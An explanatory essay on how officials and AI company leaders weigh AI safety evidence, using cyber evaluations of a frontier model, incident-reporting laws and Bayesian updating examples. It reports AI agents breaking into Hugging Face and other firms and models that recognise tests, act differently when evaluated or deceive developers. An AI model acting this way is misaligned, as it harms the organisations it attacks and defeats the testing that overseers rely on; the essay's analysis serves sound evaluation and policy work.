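# How policymakers and AI company leaders update on AI safety evidence, and how to present it to them

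## What AI safety evidence is and who acts on it

AI safety evidence is information about what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave, and what harm they have caused or might cause. Officials and company leaders use it to decide whether to release a model, restrict it, pass a law or warn the public. In April 2026, for example, the company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set it a series of hacking exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two British ministers cited AISI's testing in an open letter, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026), and urged every company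 board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting.

The ministers' letter omitted a warning from AISI's testers that their simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that they could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The omission hardly mattered for the letter's advice. The ministers asked firms to fix outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups, and a model that can break into badly defended networks is reason enough to do that. But a reader who used the letter to judge the danger to a well-guarded bank would have drawn a conclusion that the tests did not support.

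An AI safety result may change a minister's beliefs more or less than it should. Researchers have run experiments on how much evidence changes the beliefs of real officials, meaning people who make public policy or advise on it. Most of these experiments concern social programmes and public services. Their findings apply only partly to AI, because AI test results go out of date within months and the company that knows most about a model usually also wants to sell it.

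### Evaluations, incident reports and forecasts

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run most of them on their own models, and government bodies and independent testers run others. AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a longer exercise on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

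A success in a test of this kind shows the minimum a model can do. AISI concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. A failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do. Mythos Preview did not finish a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its skill with industrial systems remained unknown. Its scores were also still rising when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which had not been announced with a new product launch. It finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the increase on the company network. The first completions of Cooling Tower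 are better evidence that the model had improved.

Incident reports describe what went wrong, or nearly did, when a model acted outside the limits its developer or user had set, or when someone used it to do harm. Companies write many of them, and others come from employees, victims, journalists and members of the public. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and three other firms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Such a report shows that this can happen outside a simulation, which no evaluation can do. But it gives almost no idea how often it happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times similar agents ran without trouble, and nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed.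 If the number of reports doubles in a year, the models may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or companies may have started looking harder for incidents.

Forecasts are estimates of what AI will be able to do, or what harm it will cause, by some future date. They come from research groups, surveys of experts and AI companies. Kendall and Jarvis's letter provided a basis for one by citing AISI's estimate that the most advanced models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over a year, the older rate gives slightly less than a threefold increase and the newer one an eightfold increase. The ministers told businesses to plan for rapid growth over the next year. That assumes the trend will hold, which the tests behind the estimate cannot establish.

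Governments still have to rely on forecasts, because laws are slow. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, records that the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. The audits the law requires begin in January 2028. At AISI's faster rate, capabilities would double more than four times between those dates. But nobody can check a forecast when the decision has to be made, and even afterwards a single outcome is weak evidence of whether "a 30% chance" was a good estimate.

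### From the tester to the decision-maker

Government testing bodies receive models and data from companies and produce evidence for the rest of government. The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. CAISI's reports also use evidence from outside its own tests. For example, its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew partly on results that Z.ai had reported.

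How widely such findings circulate depends on the government in office. Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while agencies set up a classified process, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). A letter that month from the Office of Senator Ted Budd cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had restricted the unit. Under such a process, legislators without access to classified material would depend on what the companies chose, or were legally required, to tell them.

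Ministers and other executive officials can act within days, as Kendall and Jarvis did. So can regulators, who apply existing rules to particular firms. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the security implications of advanced AI. The letter, *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*, links to both AISI's evaluation and the ministers' letter. Operators would find the warning about missing defenders in the evaluation but not in the ministers' letter.

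Legislators are usually further from the tests. Committee staff summarise a bill and the case for it before members vote. The California State Assembly analysis of the state's AI safety bill, for instance, explains how the bill defines catastrophic risk and a reportable incident. Such advisers matter a great deal because few ministers or legislators will read a technical report themselves, so most won't see what the adviser leaves out.

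Governments often have too few advisers who can judge AI safety evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between April and July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they thought the US government had no reliable way to verify AI companies' claims about their models and had to "take capability claims on faith rather than measurement". They also worried that relying on the industry's expertise would let the industry shape its own regulation. These are opinions from people whose field would gain from more spending on testing, but the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models had made a similar complaint a year earlier. They said that nobody at the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models, had the job of following the frontier of AI development. In the US, IAPS, the think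 tank that published *After Mythos*, has proposed a central federal hub to pass information about AI risk between intelligence agencies, CAISI and the agencies that defend networks.

Company leaders see evidence about their own models before anyone else, and they have the most to lose from bad news. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for AI developers, is meant to address this. It calls for a board committee or similar body to oversee the largest risks, and for a senior executive who does not also run research or product development to monitor them.

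### What companies must now send or publish

Companies used to share most of this evidence by choice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York deadlines below come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

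In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The voluntary code sets the precise reporting deadlines and gives companies one accepted way to comply.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Test results |
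|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Published summary with each new model; summary of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
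| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 August 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Full report on the model to the AI Office by the day of release |

The EU code is also the only one of these texts that explicitly calls for forecasts. Companies that sign it estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far, and they explain their assumptions.

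The state laws have a large gap. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody would probably fall outside the definition, unless it had also deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU code calls for a serious breach of that kind to be reported within five days. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks, which the AI Office was looking into. Stanciuc reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the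 companies' replies and that formal investigations could begin that month.

Legislators will see little of what the states collect. Incident reports are exempt from California's and New York's public records laws. Legislators are sure to get only a yearly summary, with names removed and cases combined, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. California officials may pass on individual reports sooner but are not required to.

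### Evidence, belief and decision

When people say that a government "ignored the evidence", they may be questioning whether the evidence was sound, whether officials changed their beliefs by the right amount, or whether the decision followed from those beliefs. Unsound evidence calls for better tests, officials who updated too little or too much call for better presentation, and a decision that didn't follow from what officials believed calls for a political argument about costs and priorities.

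The soundness of evidence depends on the test, incident or forecast itself, whether or not an official ever sees the result. AISI's evaluation does well on soundness because its testers stated what they had measured and where the exercise differed from a real network.

Judging whether a belief moved as it should requires knowing what the person thought beforehand. Researchers call that earlier belief the prior, the later one the posterior, and the change between them the update. A small update can be correct, if the official already expected the result or the test was weak; the next section gives the arithmetic. Four biases can push an update off course:

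- Variance neglect is giving precise and imprecise results more similar weight than their precision warrants.
- Asymmetric optimism is updating more on results that are better than expected than on results that fall equally far below expectation.
- Motivated reasoning is reading evidence so that it fits an attitude or interest one already has.
- A preference for confirming evidence is seeking, citing or trusting evidence that agrees with what one already believes.

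The decision is the easiest of the three to observe, but it is a poor guide to the other two, as the American response to Mythos illustrates. When Anthropic previewed the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms. In early May the White House considered an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new medicines. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the White House retreated from it within 48 hours. The order that President Trump issued on 2 June asks companies to voluntarily give the government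 access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

CSIS analysts concluded that Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little, and they partly attributed the softer text to the influence of technology executives. That is a fair reading of the policy, but it doesn't show that officials doubted the tests. A person can believe an evaluation and still think that strict rules would cost too much or give China an advantage. Officials also summoned the country's bankers, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought Mythos was harmless.

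## Working out how far a result should change a belief

To judge whether an official changed a belief too much or too little, we need to know how much change the evidence justified. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, lets us calculate this from three numbers: the prior (the probability given to the claim before seeing the result), the chance of getting the result if the claim is true, and the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

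### Yes-or-no claims

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 60% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when a model doesn't. The easiest way to work out what a result means is to imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 have the ability and 900 do not.

| Test result | Models with the ability | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the ability |
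|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 45 | 60 of 105, about 57% |
| Negative | 40 | 855 | 40 of 895, about 4.5% |

A positive result should move the adviser from 10% to about 57%. The adviser should still be far from certain because models without the ability are so much more common that, even though few of them trigger false alarms, the false alarms are nearly as numerous as the true detections.

Odds give the same answer faster. The adviser's prior odds are 1 to 9. A positive result is 12 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it (60% divided by 5%). This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. For a negative result the ratio is 40% divided by 95%, about 0.42, which lowers the belief to 4.5%. A result with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the belief.

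The positive result raises the adviser's belief by 47 percentage points, and the negative one lowers it by only 5.5. Both changes are correct, though a colleague who watched them might suspect alarmism. Before the test, the adviser should expect a positive result 10.5% of the time and a negative one 89.5% of the time, so a small chance of a large rise balances a large chance of a small fall. This holds for every test, because someone who expects a result to leave them more worried on average should already be more worried. Unequal movement is therefore not in itself bias. To show asymmetric optimism, a researcher has to compare reactions to good and bad results that deserve equal weight.

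Now suppose the test detects the ability only 20% of the time. A negative result then lowers the adviser's estimate only slightly, to about 8.6%, so it is reasonable for an official to give that result little weight. But an official who is told only that "testers found no dangerous ability" can't tell whether the test catches 60% of cases or 20%.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence of safety

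Many safety tests send a model a long list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a result with no failures on such a test should change a belief. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 requests. A model that complies with 0.5% of harmful requests is about 14 times as likely to get through all 520 without a failure as one that complies with 1%. If an official thought there was a 10% chance that the tested model was the less safe of these two, a result with no failures should lower that to 0.8%. This is strong evidence, and Kaur cites it against critics who call safety benchmarks worthless.

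A clean result is much weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the worse model complies once in 1,000 requests and the safer one once in 2,000, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to get through 520 requests without a failure, and the official's probability that the model is the worse one falls from 10% to 7.9%. The worse model would pass this test 59% of the time. Zero failures in 520 requests rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.57%. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would still comply about 5,000 times in a million such requests.

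Even these figures overstate how much the test shows, because they treat every request as a separate trial. Benchmark writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 25 requests per template and a modest correlation between them, Kaur's correction means that 520 requests provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. The harm rates in these examples are assumptions, since companies publish few real ones. But whatever the exact rates, frequent dangers are easier to rule out than rare ones, and catastrophic dangers are usually expected to be rare.

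A reader also needs to know how often the test catches the ability when it is there. Testers can measure this detection rate by running the same test on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. Without it, the adviser in the first example cannot tell whether a negative result means a probability of 4.5% or 8.6%, so the detection rate is the first thing to ask for when a company reports a negative result.

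Tests are probably worst at detecting a dangerous capability just after a model acquires it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which danger runs along a single scale and tests never raise false alarms. If an AI model is a distance d past a capability threshold and the tests have a constant sensitivity r, they miss the crossing with probability e^(−rd). Right at the threshold, d is close to zero, so the tests nearly always miss it. When r times d reaches 1, they still miss it 37% of the time. Real dangers don't fall on a single scale, but in general a model that has only just acquired an ability gives testers few chances to see it, which delays detection.

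How low the probability of danger must be before release makes sense depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only when that probability is below about 1%. The adviser's negative result leaves it at 4.5%, so an official can accept the result in full, update by exactly the right amount and still hold the model back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records a similar response in 2025, when several companies released new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

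### Measured quantities

Other results are amounts. A study might measure how many percentage points an AI model adds to a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. For amounts, the Bayesian standard is a weighted average of what the person expected and what the study found:

posterior mean = prior mean + k × (result − prior mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + result variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (for a belief) or the standard error (for a study). The updating weight, k, is the share of the gap that the person should close. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compares how officials who work on development programmes update their beliefs with what this formula prescribes.

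In an invented example, an official expects the model to add 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and a study finds 20. If the study's standard error is 5, both variances are 25, k is one half, and the official should move to 12.5. If the standard error is 15, the result variance is 225, k is one tenth, and the official should move only to 6.5. Both studies would produce the same headline, but the confidence interval would run from about 10 to 30 for the precise study and from about −9 to 49 for the imprecise one. Someone who reached nearly the same estimate after either study would be showing variance neglect.

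How far the official should move depends as much on their own confidence as on the study's precision. With a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, the precise study should move the official only to about 7. This smaller update is right only if their confidence rests on good earlier evidence, but the formula gives the same result even if it doesn't.

A study's standard error also leaves out how much the true effect varies between settings. Vivalt and Coville add this variation to the result's variance, because a programme that worked in one country may do less in another. AI results vary with the model version, the tools it can use and the user's skill. If true effects differ between settings with a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the precise study rises from 25 to 125, k falls to one sixth, and the official should move to 7.5 instead of 12.5.

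### What lowers the weight a result deserves

Testers often don't try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. AISI's limit on text, measured in tokens (fragments of words), can hide abilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8% of hacking tasks only when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 per attempt. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated that the best models could complete 2-hour tasks about 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and roughly 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million. More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. But a model's failure deserves little weight if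 scores were still rising when the test stopped, as they were for Mythos Preview.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the typical paper used models well behind the best available at the time of testing. The gap was smaller among papers that stated their test dates. The study estimated that 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. It did not repeat any tests with newer models, so some of the reported failures may still hold. Even so, an official who reads that AI cannot do something should look for the model's name and release date before changing their view much.

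Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each major company did best. Recognising a test could make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well or hides an ability in response, or more dangerous, if it behaves badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

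It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which such reasoning made them take fewer covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

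A clean result is weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested, because a badly behaved model is then more likely to pass. In the extreme case, a badly behaved model behaves perfectly whenever it is tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that behavioural tests cannot distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one, and trained a small model to show that this pattern is possible. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so a prior of 10% stays at 10% after any number of clean tests. Real models recognise tests imperfectly, so their clean results are some evidence of good behaviour, but weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests.

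Benchmarks also often measure something other than what their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that scores on safety benchmarks with the same stated subject were often only weakly correlated. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely correlated with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

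A model's test results can overstate or understate its ability to do real tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that developers can train a model for any task precise enough to score automatically, which inflates results. A capable model may also fail because of an unrelated obstacle, such as a login puzzle or a usage limit. When the researchers asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, it succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. A single success like this is good evidence that an agent can do the task, but poor evidence of how reliably it would.

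Studies of novices show how much the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a large effect that was clearly not due to chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The paper's explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. An official who wants to know whether AI helps novices in a laboratory should give the laboratory trial more weight. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

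Evidence about AI systems escaping human control has the widest gap between test conditions and the real world. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviours that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving developers. None scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. An official who reads it as "unlikely" is mistaken, because weak evidence should leave a belief close to where it started rather than push it towards zero. The evidence may stay weak, because realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours could be irresponsible to run.

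Several reports may rest on one source. Three independent clean tests of the kind in the first example would lower the adviser's estimate from 10% to 0.8%, low enough for release on the cost figures above, but three reports about a single clean test would lower it only to 4.5%. The overlap is often hard to see. About two in five of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused existing material. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by an AI model tended to agree even when they covered different subjects, so the agreement may come from the scoring method. A government assessment that draws partly on a developer's own figures, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did, is not fully independent of the developer's report.

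Selective publication can greatly change how far a result should move a belief. Suppose ten teams independently run the test in the first example, and readers hear only that at least one team got a positive result. Even if the model lacks the ability, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests raises a false alarm. The adviser's belief should then rise from 10% to about 22%, not 57%. If the teams published everything and the other nine results were negative, the belief should fall below 0.1%. Uuk and colleagues think their sample probably contains too many striking positive findings, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. A company selling a model has an incentive to publish clean results instead, so a clean result that it chose to publish deserves less weight than one that it had to publish whatever the outcome.

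If one of these problems could push the result either up or down, the reader should increase the result variance, which reduces k. If it pushes the result in a known direction, as a tight token limit does, the reader should also adjust the result itself before averaging. Nobody has measured most of these errors well enough to do this exactly, but a rough adjustment is still better than treating the published standard error as the whole uncertainty.

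### When reasonable people stay apart

Two sensible people can see the same evidence, follow the rule and still disagree, because the formula includes a personal prior. This is a natural objection to using it as a standard. The disagreement can also look worse afterwards. If one minister gives the dangerous ability a 2% chance and another gives it 30%, the positive test should move them to about 20% and 84%. The gap between them grows from 28 percentage points to 64, although neither has made a mistake.

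People can reasonably hold different priors. Vivalt and Coville found that officials, aid agency staff and researchers began with different expectations about development programmes but showed no significant differences in bias. They concluded that the biases "cannot fully explain differences in beliefs" and suggested that the groups had previously seen different evidence. The same could easily happen with AI. A regulator who has read classified test results and a legislator who has seen only a company's summary have good reason to start with different priors.

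The standard still constrains both ministers, because it applies to how much they change their beliefs, not to the beliefs they end up with. If they agree on how good the test is, both should multiply their odds by 12. A minister who stayed at 2% would be wrong, and so would one who jumped from 30% to 99%. More independent evidence should also bring their beliefs closer together. After three positive tests, they would be at about 97% and 99.9%. This convergence may never happen in AI, because a new model often replaces the old one before anyone has run three independent tests. Repeating behavioural tests also will not settle an argument about a model's intentions if the model can tell it is being tested.

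The ministers may also disagree about the test itself. One may think it detects the ability 60% of the time and the other 20%. The same positive result should then multiply the first minister's odds by 12 and the second's by 4. Testers can often settle this disagreement, unlike one about priors, by running a positive control. But a minister who dislikes a result can also dismiss it by deciding afterwards that the test was poor. Recording both the prior and the opinion of the test before the result arrives guards against this. A minister who then wants to downgrade the test should have to point to something new about how the testers ran it.

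## Measuring what officials believe before and after they see evidence

To compare an official's update with Bayes' rule, someone has to record what the official believed before and after seeing a result. Governments almost never do this, and few researchers have managed it. The most thorough attempt is by Vivalt and Coville, who questioned 400 people. They found most of them through week-long workshops that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank ran between 2017 and 2019, where government staff and researchers jointly plan a study of a particular programme. They found the rest at the two banks' headquarters in Washington, where interviewers set up a table by the cafeteria.

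Only 21% of the sample, about 84 people, worked for governments, while 40% worked for development banks and aid agencies and 39% were researchers. The government employees were programme officers, monitoring specialists and mid-level ministry staff. Vivalt and Coville wanted such people because senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from these staff, as they also do with AI.

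### Beliefs as weights in bins

How much a person should update depends on how sure they were beforehand, so Vivalt and Coville asked for a range of beliefs instead of a single best guess. Participants considered hypothetical cash-transfer and school-meals programmes in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. A screen showed 15 bins covering effects on enrolment from −5 to +10 percentage points, and participants used sliders to say how likely they thought each was. They first practised on a question about the weather.

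The bins add a measure of how sure officials are of their best guess. For example, two hypothetical officials, A and B, would both give 2 points as their best guess, but A is much surer of it than B.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25% on 1 point, 50% on 2, 25% on 3 | 20% on each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points |
| Prior variance | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correct k after two precise studies (each ±2 points) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
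| Correct k after two less precise studies (each ±3 points) | 0.30 | 0.63 |

After giving their priors, participants saw bar charts of two imaginary studies of the same programme. The researchers randomised whether the news was good or bad. Good news meant one result 2 points above the person's stated expectation and one 1 point below it, and bad news was the reverse. Someone who expected 2 points would see either 4 and 1, or 0 and 3. The researchers also randomised whether the charts showed no confidence intervals, or intervals of 2 or 3 points either side. Participants then set the sliders again, and the researchers calculated each person's k from the two sets of answers.

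Because of the random draw, people who received good news were otherwise similar, on average, to people who received bad news. If the first group closed more of the gap, the direction of the news was the likely reason. As Vivalt explains in *Variance neglect*, a person with variance neglect may still give an imprecise study somewhat less weight, so testing for this bias also requires comparing each person's k with the k Bayes' rule gives for the same prior and results.

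### What the study found

Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and had narrower priors, although they said they knew the programmes less well. Their higher expectations were not obviously wrong. Among 36 real estimates of how cash transfers affect enrolment, those between 0 and 10 points averaged 4.4, and the officials' guesses were spread in much the same way. Their certainty is harder to defend, because each official was fairly sure of a narrow range of effects even though the group's expectations varied widely.

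Participants updated more on good news than on bad news. Among those with weights between −0.5 and 1.5, good news raised k by 0.17, so they closed about 17 percentage points more of the gap. The typical participant behaved as if the results had been 0.23 points higher than they were. People also treated the results as more precise than they were.

Vivalt and Coville then simulated the effect of these habits over time, using participants' actual priors and results modelled on the real cash-transfer studies. After six studies, about as many as a topic in development economics usually gets, the typical respondent would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while a Bayesian with the same prior would expect 4.1. The respondent's 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide, and the Bayesian's 3.2. If both intervals are symmetrical, the respondent's runs from 3.4 to 5.6 and the Bayesian's from 2.5 to 5.7. The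 upper ends are almost the same, so the practical mistake is to rule out a disappointing effect of around 3 points, which the Bayesian would still consider plausible. The errors remained even after 50 simulated studies.

In a separate part of the experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small fund of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. This time, participants saw randomly selected real results. Those who saw estimates 1 point higher gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the fund. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. People who underuse information about precision when they state beliefs may still spend cautiously when they see that a result is uncertain.

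### How far to trust it

Vivalt and Coville found the biases by asking about imaginary programmes, and they chose not to reward correct answers because they thought officials might fear giving a wrong one. Participants still seem to have taken the task seriously, spending a median of 32 minutes on it with an interviewer beside them. An official with a career or a budget at stake might reason more carefully, or might be more tempted to believe what suits them.

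Only about a third of eligible people at the workshops took part, and only 10% of the past attendees the team e-mailed. The low workshop rate is less of a concern because interviewers could only work during breaks and ran out of time while people were still volunteering. A larger problem is that everyone at these events had chosen to spend a week learning about evaluation or was there to teach it, and legislators without that interest might react differently.

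The updating weights are noisy. Only 55% fell between 0 and 1, where any sensible mixture of prior and evidence should lie. The rest imply that people moved away from the evidence or overshot it. The design probably caused much of this, because the two results averaged only half a point above or below the person's stated expectation. Official A in the table should move from 2 to about 2.25 after precise good news. If A pushed a slider slightly too far and ended at 2.6, the calculated k would be 1.2, which would look like a failure of reasoning. An experiment on AI evidence could avoid this by using results much further from people's priors.

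The evidence for asymmetric optimism holds up in most of the checks, but not all. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the weights between 0 and 1, the effect of good news fell by more than half, to 0.08, and could have been due to chance. The evidence for variance neglect is weaker, since only one of three direct comparisons between wide and narrow intervals was statistically significant. The paper's separate experiment on confidence intervals supports variance neglect more clearly, but its participants were paid online workers instead of officials.

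The study detected no differences in bias between officials, aid staff and researchers, but it had too few officials to rule them out. In one comparison, the difference between officials and online workers in how much they favoured good news had a 95% interval of about −0.41 to +0.17. The average effect of good news in that comparison was 0.09, so officials could be several times as biased as the average participant or not biased at all. These results don't justify telling a minister that research has shown officials to be no more biased than experts.

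The study gives good reason to watch for optimism and excess certainty about AI evidence, but its figures shouldn't be used to correct anyone's beliefs. Participants judged effects on a scale they understood, from studies they knew to be repeats of one another. An official reading about an AI model often has results from only one test, on an unfamiliar scale, and the developer has an interest in the answer. It also isn't always clear which AI results are good news, since a highly capable model may please an economics ministry and alarm a security agency.

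### What officials believe about AI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent figures, from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 national security experts. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so officials who advise the same government start from very different priors. Most respondents (63%) also thought that AI with roughly human-level general ability would arrive by 2032.

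Respondents also estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and gave the highest risk they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. Only one in four respondents put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, so many of the 61% must have set their limit below 10%. Even a small estimate can therefore be enough to make an official want action.

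*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the survey's launch, one of its authors described respondents as "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control" within ten years. But the median probability respondents gave was 33%, so at least half of them thought it would probably not happen. An adviser who heard only the launch would badly misreport what colleagues believe.

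The sample isn't typical of officials. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey was a partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The survey also measured their views only once, between 30 April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos, and 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how much their views had changed since, but not how much of the change came from the hack rather than from everything else they had read in the meantime.

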